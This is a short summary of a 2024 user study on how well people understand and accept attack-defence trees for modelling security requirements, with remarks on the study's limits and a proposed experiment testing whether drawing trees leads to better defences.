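*Assessing the Understandability and Acceptance of Attack-Defense Trees for Modelling Security Requirements* (2024) reports what it calls the first empirical study of the quality of attack-defence trees with users. Participants scored above 0.76 on average for effectiveness, one of the study's measures of understanding. They did better on practical tasks, such as reading or extending an existing tree. Their ability to apply the trees was related to how useful they found them.

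The study tested whether people understood and accepted the trees, and left comparison with other methods, preferably written ones, to later work. Someone can read a tree correctly and still buy the wrong defence because its numbers are wrong or a branch is missing. No published study seems to have measured whether analysts who draw a tree choose better defences than those who don't. To test this directly, researchers could give two groups the same process and budget, have only one group draw a tree, and let independent attackers try to get past each group's defences.
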